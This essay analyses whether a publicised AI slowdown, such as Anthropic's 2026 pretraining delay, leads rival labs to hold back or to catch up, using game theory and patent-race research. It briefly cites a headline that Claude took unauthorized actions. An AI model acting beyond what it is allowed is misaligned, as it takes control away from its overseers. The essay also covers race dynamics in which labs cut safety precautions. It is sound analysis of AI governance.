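# Does a visible AI slowdown reassure competitors or invite them to catch up?

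## What is a visible slowdown, and how can competitors respond to it?

A visible slowdown is a delay, a pause or a withheld release at an artificial intelligence (AI) company that people outside the company learn about, whether or not they can check it. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies whose best models are among the most capable. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, slowed parts of their work in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. Competitors could feel reassured by a slowdown and hold back too, or they could use it to catch up. People who follow the industry disagree about which is more likely.

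On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to strengthen its security and improve alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as people intend, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it had not made enough progress by January. A day later, Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether any other company would do the same.

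Amodei is counting on some competitors to follow a good example, but he expects others to exploit a full stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that carried the announcement, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practice at one company spreads to others. When a recruit tells Amodei that a particular safety practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

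### What a company can slow and what it can leave running

Developers make a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL) training, developers reward the model when it succeeds at tasks. Once the model works well enough, the company's staff start using it, including for research on the next model. Public release comes last, and companies sometimes give selected partners access before then.

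Internal use has become a large part of the competition, so a model that no customer can buy may still help its maker advance. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Amodei's proposals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, ABC News reported.

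Anthropic's autumn shows that a company can slow some stages of AI development while others continue. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, pointed out that the delay affected an unreleased generation of models and left the current ones on sale. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research and development continued, while the company postponed the general release of some other frontier models until it could detect misuse better. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, adds that Anthropic held back the full internal deployment of one advanced model for more testing.

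A company can also redirect staff. Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work by the start of September, and its product teams stopped developing new features for a time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described these measures alongside similar ones at OpenAI and noted that neither company was stopping.

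A six-week delay to one stage need not set Anthropic back by six weeks, because research continues in the meantime and staff can use any better methods they find in the postponed run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, summarises modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland, who works at the group, thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how AI research speeds up, and it doesn't measure how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic stays.

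### Four things that people call a pause

Writers use the terms for AI slowdowns loosely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) uses "paused" for what Amodei called a delay. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car, a distinction the blogger Zvi quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Either can be a visible slowdown, but what the company does matters more to competitors than which term is used, because some actions leave far more evidence than others.

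A company may only state an intention, which outsiders can read but which doesn't require the company to change its work. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) expressed a common suspicion about this statement, that a pause among competitors would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, since the revenue would continue. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. A programmer writing in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* noted that OpenAI's statement included no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

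A delayed training run changes what the company does, but outsiders see almost nothing of it. The programmer objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day pretraining began. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised the possibility, which no public evidence rules out, that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and computing power for later training stages as part of its normal cycle.

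There is some evidence, however, that the delay was real. In its S-1, the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had already disclosed a decision to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even the programmer at techtrenches.dev believes Anthropic moved something. Another commenter on the post argued that such a public fake pause would probably provoke a whistleblower.

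Withholding a release is easier to observe, because customers know whether they can use a model. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. But outsiders can't see whether the model was ready for sale or how heavily the company used it internally in the meantime. A rival that saw no product on the market could easily underestimate how much the developer was still gaining from the model.

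The hardest slowdown to observe is a limit on using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before it uses that model to make future models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. techtrenches.dev complained that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt, and that Amodei mentioned no one who would check the 14-day wait or publish a log of which jobs had used the model.

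The limit may nonetheless have a larger effect than the delay that made the headlines. If Anthropic kept it in place throughout the period in which AI increasingly automates its own development, Lifland's group projects that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which the group projects would delay the two milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These figures are all medians of wide distributions, but they suggest that a competitor who judges a slowdown by its publicity could badly misjudge its size.

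Outside examiners might let others see more of what a company is doing. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the promise but reported that the labs are not giving the full access it implied, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR's researchers spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

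### How far ahead the leaders are

The lead is the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. Outsiders usually have to estimate it from release dates, which can mislead. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, so dating its progress by the public release would have placed it up to four months too late.

In the passage StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He gave these figures to explain why six weeks is a very substantial delay. He has an interest in estimating short leads, because the shorter they are, the more Anthropic appears to be giving up.

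Zvi thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei does, especially if the lead is judged by whether Chinese developers could push the frontier much further themselves. Lifland says only that the lead is nowhere near the "many years" of slowdown he considers necessary to make the risk very small, which is compatible with Amodei's range but also with considerably longer leads. Neither gives a figure in months or a measurement, so Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is best treated as an informed insider's guess.

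On Amodei's numbers, six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, and 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one. Both calculations assume that the leader loses a full six weeks of progress. If Lifland's modelling is more accurate, the leader loses a small fraction of that.

### What a rival can do

A simple example helps to separate the possible responses. Suppose that the leader is thirteen weeks ahead and stops all work for six weeks.

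The rival may match the leader by slowing down because the leader did. If it also stops for six weeks, the lead is still thirteen weeks when both resume. Companies can match a safety practice without matching a change of speed, as OpenAI did when it followed Anthropic in promising embedded evaluators. OpenAI's statement about superintelligence did not match Anthropic's delay, because it did not commit the company to any particular slowdown.

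If the rival carries on at its usual pace, the lead falls to seven weeks, even if the rival's managers never noticed the pause. Google may be an example. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and it says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents.

The rival has to decide to speed up, which it could do by putting more computing power into training, shortening its safety tests or bringing a release forward. If it works 50% faster for the six weeks, it makes nine weeks' worth of progress and cuts the lead to four weeks. The leader may then feel that pausing again is too risky.

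A rival may also go after the pausing firm's customers and staff, whether or not the technical gap narrows. How much it can win depends on what the firm has slowed. Delaying a training run leaves the firm's existing products on sale, whereas withholding a finished model lets rivals supply the customers who want one like it. Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months by holding back Mythos.

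He also thinks restraint can attract staff, and he says many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. Zvi cautions that candidates may name a safety practice as their reason for joining because they want to seem a good cultural fit, and that rival companies could then overrate how much it matters in recruiting.

Whichever of these a rival appears to be doing, we can't conclude from its conduct alone that it is responding to the slowdown, because it might have done the same anyway. Google launched the first of its four models in mid-October, before Anthropic's prospectus had made the delay public, and the last twelve days before Amodei's essay. It is hard to see how Google could have trained any of them in response. The releases are consistent with Google keeping to its own schedule, and they are weak evidence of how it will behave now that it knows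 about the slowdown.

Apparent restraint needs the same scrutiny, because two companies can slow down within weeks of each other for separate reasons. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post said that OpenAI also had to slow down during the autumn, by about as much as Anthropic, because of its own safety problems. An observer who saw only the timing might conclude that one company had matched the other.

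Speeding up may be the hardest response to identify, because progress can accelerate even when no competitor pauses. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, but the estimate covers only that company. If AI tools are helping other developers to a similar degree, many of them will move faster in January than they did in November whatever Anthropic does. In the example above, a rival that had always planned to work 50% faster would cut the lead by nine weeks without responding to the pause at all. Six of those weeks would come from the leader's pause and three from the rival's existing plans.

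## Why might a rival answer a pause with restraint?

The argument that a rival will hold back is that companies race partly because they are afraid of losing to one another. When the leader pauses, the others have less to fear from it, so they can slow down as well.

The argument can fail at any step. A company may race mainly because it wants the prize, not because it is afraid. It may be more afraid of another competitor that has not paused. Or it may feel safe and still see no reason to stop.

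### What the rival stands to gain

A simple game shows that a rival's choice depends heavily on what it wants. Suppose the leader and a rival each choose to show restraint or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are the value of each outcome to the rival.

| | Leader restrains itself | Leader races |
|---|---|---|
| Rival restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| Rival races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival thinks the leader will hold back with probability p, the rival can expect an average payoff of 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is better only when p is above 2/3.

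A pause can lead a rival to hold back in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to restrain itself too. Let p be the probability the rival assigns to the other side's restraint. If p is 1/2, the rival will race, because its expected payoff is 2.5 from racing and 2 from restraint. If the pause persuades it that p is 3/4, the payoffs become 2.75 from racing and 3 from restraint, so it holds back.

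If racing alone is worth 5 to the rival instead of 3, the rival does better by racing whether or not the leader does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the leader holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the leader races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and no one-off reassurance can help, because the rival will race even if it is certain that the leader will hold back. So the argument depends heavily on whether the rival would rather get ahead alone or see everyone slow down. Outsiders can't observe that preference, and a company's executives, investors and researchers may not agree on it.

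Companies compete for years, however, and repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side holds back until the other races, then races for good. A rival that races first gains 1 in that round (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). If it values each round at δ times the one before, its later losses total 2δ/(1 − δ). It should hold back if that total is at least 1, which happens when δ is 1/3 or more.

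If a round lasts a few months, ordinary impatience alone leaves a company's δ well above one third. But δ also reflects the chance that there will be a next round, and a company may believe that whoever automates AI research first will win permanently. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the current round will decide the winner, the threat of later punishment won't deter it.

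Slow detection also raises the minimum δ needed for restraint. If the leader takes two rounds to notice that the rival is racing, δ must be at least 0.58, and if it takes three, at least 0.69. The threat is crude too, because a single false alarm would set both companies racing for good.

Trust still matters in the repeated game because permanent racing is also stable. If one company always races, the other gains nothing by stopping alone. When δ = 1/2 and each company chooses between conditional restraint and permanent racing, the rival's total payoff is 8 if both choose restraint, 7 if only the rival races, 4 if both race and 2 if only the leader races. The rival should choose restraint only if it thinks the leader will do so with probability above 2/3, the same threshold as in the one-off assurance game.

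All this assumes that the leader's restraint depends on the rival's. When Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, however, he tied any extension to the company's own progress on safety. Under those terms, a rival would not change the delay's length by matching it or by racing.

### Is the rival afraid, and of whom?

In the classic paper *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) used Rousseau's story of a group of hunters to show how fear can keep rivals competing when none of them wants to. If the hunters all stay at their posts, they will trap a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who doubts the others will go after the rabbit anyway. If he voices his doubts, the others become more likely to leave.

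Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem Jervis called the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, but that navy also threatened any country with a coast. Similarly, an AI company that speeds up only to avoid falling behind can give its competitors a reason to speed up.

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited, the 0 in the table, drives the dilemma most strongly. Some AI executives give this fear as a reason for carrying on. Amodei, for example, points to authoritarian states. He has reason to emphasise fear, since it sounds better than revenue, but he also describes commercial competition as a very real pressure towards lower standards. Most companies probably race out of both fear and desire for revenue, and a pause can ease only the fear.

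Mistaking a rival's ambition for fear can be dangerous. Jervis observed that people who understand the security dilemma are more likely to treat an aggressor as if it were merely insecure. British leaders were inclined to believe that Hitler wanted only limited and legitimate changes, partly because of their views about how the First World War began, and they tried to appease him. A developer that paused to calm a rival determined to win would give up part of its lead and get nothing in return.

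Even a frightened rival may not feel much safer after a pause. Jervis pointed out that statesmen cannot bind their successors, and the same is true of chief executives. A rival that expects the leader to resume within weeks gets only brief relief.

There are also several frontier developers, and one company's pause is little evidence of what the others will do. Suppose restraint benefits the rival only if three other companies all hold back, and each does so independently with the same probability. That probability must be above 87% for the chance that all three hold back to exceed 2/3. A pause that would have been quite reassuring between two companies may make almost no difference among four.

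The claim that a rival is more able to hold back when it has less to fear is better supported. Jervis argued that a state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to act at the first ambiguous sign of danger and can wait to see what the other side does. In the game above, if being the only one to hold back were worth 1 to the rival instead of 0, the rival should restrain itself when p is above 1/2, rather than 2/3.

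A pause could encourage restraint by giving a follower spare time. A follower that works through a six-week pause can later hold back for up to six weeks and, even if the leader races in the meantime, end up no worse off than before the pause. Whether it would rather keep the time it gained depends again on what it wants.

### Small steps with an invitation to match

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought that one side could start reducing tension without waiting for an agreement. He called his method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction (GRIT) and described it in a 1962 book as "an arms race in reverse" (quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, 1987). He saw President Kennedy's 1963 halt to nuclear tests in the atmosphere as a real-world trial of GRIT.

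*Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) sets out ten rules for a country that wants a rival to return its restraint. The country should begin with small steps that leave its defences intact, and announce each one in advance as part of a deliberate policy. The announcement should invite the other side to respond in some form. The country must then carry out the step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything, and make it as easy to verify as possible. If the other side reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If it doesn't, the country continues with steps of about the same size.

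Osgood advised against specifying how the opponent should respond, because an invitation that is too exact sounds like a demand and implies a threat. He believed that reciprocating voluntarily softens an opponent's attitude more than anything done to it. He also warned against opening with a large, abrupt move, which an opponent might interpret as a lack of confidence and answer with more aggression. On that reasoning, a company that suddenly stopped all its work might embolden its rivals more than one that delayed a single training run.

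Osgood's advice to continue without reciprocation seems to conflict with the repeated game, in which restraint survives because each side punishes racing. He answers that the initiator's steps get bigger only if the other side responds, so an opportunist can never take much. That limits how much the initiator can lose, but it gives the opponent less reason to reciprocate than a threat to stop would.

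Anthropic has followed some of these rules more closely than others. It promised embedded evaluators, a limited step that did not depend on other companies acting, and OpenAI matched the promise. The training delay fits the rules less well, because outsiders cannot easily verify it and Anthropic told investors about it weeks before Amodei presented it to the industry as a demonstration of his principles.

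Amodei's approach to China breaks another of Osgood's rules, that conciliation and threats cannot be mixed because each destroys the credibility of the other. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He could reply that the controls preserve the lead that makes slowing down safe, and Osgood did insist that a country keep its defences while it made concessions. But a Chinese developer has an obvious reason to doubt that an American pause is friendly if the people behind it also want to restrict China's access to chips.

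Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), summarised Osgood's idea, GRIT, as taking steps small and reversible enough to be safe, but large and indisputable enough to convince an adversary that something has changed. It may be hard to find a step that is both safe and convincing. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, also cites Wheeler's 2018 objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a side that cooperates on small matters will still cooperate when the stakes rise and it has more to gain by cheating.

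### How costly the first step should be

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) examined when a first step should convince the other side. He concluded that trustworthy players can reassure each other through costly signals, which are acts that an insincere party would be unwilling to imitate. This works if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

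*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives a clear version of his model. Some players are benign and have assurance-game preferences, while others are hostile and have prisoner's-dilemma preferences. Each player knows its own type but can only guess the other's. They play two rounds, and the first can be worth more or less than the second.

If the stakes in the first round are too low, hostile players cooperate to win trust and then cheat when they can gain more. If the stakes are too high, even benign players are afraid to cooperate. At some level in between, only benign players cooperate, so cooperating shows that a player is benign.

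Kydd argued correctly that such a middle range always exists, however little the players trust each other, but the range can be very narrow. With Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, if each player sees a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, the first round works as a signal when its stakes are between two-thirds and twice those of the second round. If the chance is only one in ten, the stakes must be between 20% and 25% of those in the second round. A company would need very good judgement to choose a pause of the right size for a rival that distrusts it that much.

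Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played in randomly matched pairs for small sums of money. Cooperation in the second round was most common after first rounds with moderate stakes, as Kydd's theory implies. The players also learned more from costlier gestures, and they were right to, because benign players made fewer than 60% of cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, but nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much.

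But reassurance worked much less well than it should have. When players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a benign partner, 60% to 80% of benign pairs ended in conflict, even at moderate stakes. Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation, which makes the result more discouraging. Students playing for about a dollar are poor substitutes for executives with a company at risk, though it isn't obvious that executives would be more trusting.

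The theory implies that, to be credible, an AI company's pause should hurt enough that an opportunist would refuse to make it. Holding back a finished model that customers want to buy probably meets that test better than postponing a training run. If Anthropic's delay matters as little as the AI Futures Project estimates, a company with no real interest in restraint might have accepted the same delay for the publicity. A rival also has to see enough of the pause to judge how much the company gave up.

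### Reasons to hold back that need no trust

A rival may slow down even if it doesn't trust the leader, if the pause convinces it that the technology is more dangerous than it had thought. Katja Grace made a version of this argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She pointed out that people eat almost no sand, without a treaty, because hardly anyone wants to. Similarly, if people understood that a certain kind of AI would probably kill its makers along with everyone else, that knowledge might be enough to stop them from building it.

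She used a series of games to show that AI need not be an ordinary arms race. In her arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who builds while the other passes takes the other's 10 units, so both players should always build. She then changed the game so that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. On average, a player now gets −1 for building alone, −10 for passing while the other builds, −6 if both build and 0 if both pass. As in the assurance game, each player does best by matching the other's move, but a player should pass only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will too.

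With Grace's other numbers unchanged, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma if the risk of disaster is below 45% and an assurance game if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither should build, whatever the other does. A rival that put the risk at 40% would build even if it were certain the leader would hold back. If a pause raised the rival's estimate to 60%, it would hold back if it thought the leader more likely than not to do the same.

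Grace reports that the median researcher in her survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%, which is low enough to produce a prisoner's dilemma under the payoffs she uses. She says those payoffs are invented, however, and that human extinction would be much worse than ten times the cost of the research. At a 10% risk, building alone stops being attractive once a player counts extinction as more than eight times as bad as losing everything to a rival. Most people would surely count it that way for humanity as a whole, but it is harder to say whether a company's managers do so when they set a release date.

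Restraint can also make sense when the other side is certain to race. Grace built a second model in which each developer divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, there was a 7% chance of catastrophe from unsafe AI and the opponent put no effort into safety. The best policy was still to put all effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer was worth more than a chance of winning. Grace doubts that these models are very good, and she found that plausible changes to the numbers could change the answer. Still, they undermine the common assumption that one side must race if the other does.

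Grace (2023) wrote in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself. A rival that believed this would expect to gain little by overtaking a company that had paused.

A pause is only modest evidence of danger, though. No incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, so a competitor could easily conclude that the problem was specific to Anthropic and that its own models were fine.

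Grace also listed valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution, including human cloning, which very few countries pursue despite having no explicit agreement to avoid it. Her list is good evidence that economic pressure doesn't make every technology inevitable. But in several of her cases regulators did much of the slowing, and she doesn't describe a company that stopped because a competitor had.

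### Pressure from outside the company

Recruits, customers and regulators can make racing worth less to a company that trusts nobody. In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 5, suppose that racing also brings a loss through lost staff, lost sales or fines. If the loss is above 1, racing alone is worth less than the 4 from mutual restraint, and the game becomes an assurance game. If it is above 2, restraint is the better choice whatever the leader does. A pause might help to create that loss by giving people outside the industry something to compare other companies with.

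This is roughly how Amodei's "Race to the Top" is supposed to work. He compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand, with many people's separate choices together pushing companies towards better practices. His main evidence is that when recruits tell rivals why they chose Anthropic, he says the rivals show interest "almost without fail". He reports that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media.

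Amodei has an interest in making this claim, since it supports Anthropic's strategy and reputation. He doesn't say which practices or companies he has in mind, so outsiders cannot check it. A rival can also show interest in a practice without slowing down, for example by hiring a few more safety researchers to please recruits. And some recruits would rather work wherever the most powerful models are. Regulators are more likely than recruits to put sustained pressure on a company's pace, which is presumably one reason Amodei wants Congress to write speed limits into law.

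He acknowledges that although the Race to the Top works better for the company in front, being in front also speeds up the field. Zvi thinks this undermines the strategy. He argues that by racing to superintelligence to influence how others behave, Anthropic encourages them to race too. He also considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies speeding everyone up.

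The two men agree that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei says the example isn't quite as powerful from there, but he doesn't estimate the difference. If the difference is small, Anthropic could slow down enough to lose first place and still influence the others, while putting less pressure on them to hurry.

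## Why might a rival use a pause to catch up?

A rival can gain on a paused leader just by keeping its usual pace. Whether the pause would make it speed up depends on what it could win with more effort and whether it can work any harder.

### How much of its lead a pause costs

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and delays its main training run by a month and a half. Its small-scale research continues and recovers half a month of progress. The leader has lost one month in all, so if the rival keeps its usual pace, the lead falls to three months. If the rival works 10% faster during the delay, it makes 1.65 months of progress instead of 1.5, and the lead falls to 2.85 months.

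The leader therefore loses a month to the pause and another four or five days to the rival's reaction. The rival would have to work about 67% faster throughout the delay for its reaction to set the leader back as much as the pause does.

| | Rival keeps its pace | Rival works 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of 1.5 months, 0.5 recovered | Leader ahead by 3 months | Leader ahead by 2.85 months |
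| Pause of 6 months, nothing recovered | Rival ahead by 2 months | Rival ahead by 2.6 months |

The rival overtakes the leader during the six-month pause whether or not it speeds up. It draws level after four months at its normal pace, and about 11 days sooner if it speeds up. These figures probably overstate the rival's progress after that point, because it can no longer follow a route that the leader has already shown to work. If it then went at half speed, it would finish one month ahead instead of two.

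A leader can lose more of its lead through a slowdown with no end date than through a long pause. If it works 10% more slowly than its rival from now on, a four-month lead lasts 40 months, and if it works 25% more slowly, the lead lasts 16 months.

A pause also uses up more of a lead when the whole field is moving quickly. If every developer doubled its speed, the rival would cover in two months the distance that used to take it four. The same delay, with the same half-month recovered, would then use up half of the lead instead of a quarter. A leader that expects AI to speed up AI development therefore has a good reason to pause sooner rather than later, if it means to pause at all.

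### Why rivals might race harder when the gap is small

Economists have studied a similar contest, the patent race, in which firms spend money on research and the first to finish takes the prize. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, showed that the leader in such a race makes more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap between them shrinks.

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) explains why a rival might use a pause to catch up. In its model, two firms must each complete a research stage and then an equally difficult development stage, and each always knows how far the other has got. At every moment, each firm chooses its speed, or its probability of a breakthrough per unit of time. Each increase in speed costs more than the last.

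A firm works faster the more a breakthrough would improve its prospects. A leader that is clearly ahead already expects to do well, so finishing immediately adds relatively little. Once the follower draws level, the leader's prospects are worse, and it has more to gain from finishing. The follower's prospects improve when it catches up, but it works harder too, because one more breakthrough would now win the whole prize.

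Suppose the prize is 50, staying in the race costs 10 per unit of time, speed costs a further amount equal to its square, and firms don't discount the future. Grossman and Shapiro's equations then give the following speeds. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

| Position in the race | Speed |
|---|---|
| Both firms in the research stage | 9.3 |
| Leader, already in the development stage | 10.0 |
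| Follower, still in the research stage | 6.5 |
| Both firms in the development stage | 16.9 |

When the follower catches up, it works 2.6 times as fast as before, and the former leader works about 70% faster. If the prize is 20 instead of 50, the follower gives up as soon as it falls behind, because its expected gain from a level race wouldn't cover the cost of catching up. Grossman and Shapiro ran simulations over a wide range of prizes and costs and never found a firm that worked harder after falling behind, although they constructed an example showing that this is possible.

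*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues, 1983) also describes firms that compete vigorously when nearly even, but when one gets far enough ahead, the others drop out. If AI developers behave like this, a pause should matter most to a rival that is already close. It might also bring a company that had given up back into the race.

However, in these models the gap closes because the follower succeeds, and no firm stops on purpose. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a firm's best speed rises with its rival's speed, so the follower has less reason to hurry if the leader stands still. In the example above, a follower that expected the leader never to resume would slow from 6.5 to 3.2, the cheapest speed for doing the work.

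In this model, an open-ended halt lets a rival relax, but a short pause with an announced end could make it rush. When the same equations are extended to a pause with a known end date, the follower's best speed rises to about 10 when the time left in the pause is slightly shorter than the leader would normally need to finish. The follower then has a brief chance to draw level, and perhaps to win, before competition resumes.

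The model's exact numbers are unreliable because it assumes a single prize at the end of the race, while AI companies earn money throughout. But it does show that whether a pause invites a rival to accelerate depends heavily on when the rival expects the leader to return.

A rival's chance of catching up also depends on how quickly the leader can react. Fudenberg and colleagues found that if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. AI companies usually keep their training runs private, so a company that announces a pause may learn very late that a rival is about to pass it.

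### Disk drives and laboratory races

Evidence from real industries supports only part of this theory. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that disk-drive makers that trailed the leader innovated more, even after he allowed for differences in technological opportunity, finance and the turnover of firms. This contradicts the prediction that leaders work harder, and agrees with earlier work by Jennifer Reinganum. A common explanation is that a leader's new product partly replaces its own sales, while a follower's takes customers from other firms.

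Lerner's pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and when there were many entrants. Both conditions may apply to AI, since developers use their best models internally and several companies compete at or near the frontier.

*Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000) summarises Lerner's study as also finding that firms close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry. On that evidence, the rival to worry about during a pause would be a company a few months behind.

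Some evidence suggests that being first brings further success. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of a cut-off, here between winning and losing. They found that winners did more follow-on innovation. If the same holds in AI, a leader that lost first place during a pause might find it harder to regain than the arithmetic suggests. However, the study measured how winning a race affects a firm, not how firms behave while they are still behind, so it doesn't directly refute Lerner.

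In laboratory experiments, researchers can set the gap between competitors. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired 94 people for 470 races to 16 points, with a prize of 20 units of experimental money. In each round, a player chose no, low or high effort, which cost 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units and earned 0, 1 or 2 points. If both players made an effort, each gained an extra point, to represent what firms learn from each other's research. Some pairs started level, and in others one player began two or four points ahead.

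According to the theory being tested, players who are level should both choose high effort. If one is at least two points ahead, the follower should quit and the leader should choose low effort. Effort did peak when players were level, at nearly double the average for followers. In the longer races, players averaged 1.65 out of 2 when level, 1.47 when leading and 0.84 when following. In the shorter races, the averages were 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96.

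Followers gave up less than the theory predicts, although the averages include one-point gaps, where continuing to try is consistent with the theory. Persisting rarely helped them, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. This suggests that even a modest lead is a large advantage if the leader doesn't stop.

*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001), an earlier experiment, tested Harris and Vickers's model and found less support for it. Effort mostly didn't vary with the gap between leader and follower as the model predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind, and the races didn't turn into near-monopolies as the gap widened.

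Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018) in which stronger market competition increased research spending by neck-and-neck firms but reduced it among laggards. Together, the studies provide stronger evidence that close rivals race hard than that distant ones quit.

None of the experiments let a leader stop for safety reasons, and players in Kassab and Xie's races could see everything their opponents had done. Rival companies have much less information and far more money than the players did.

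The behaviour of distant followers in AI is also hard to interpret. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler noted that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had both said they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier. He pointed out that both companies have large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. They can therefore profit from someone else's lead, and they say they are still working towards the frontier themselves.

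### Racing by taking fewer precautions

A company can also go faster by being less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race in which each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

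Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe AI at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, where e is how much a team loses when a rival wins instead. Cutting safety is worthwhile for the second team whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to cut its own, unless the lead is large enough to allow complete safety.

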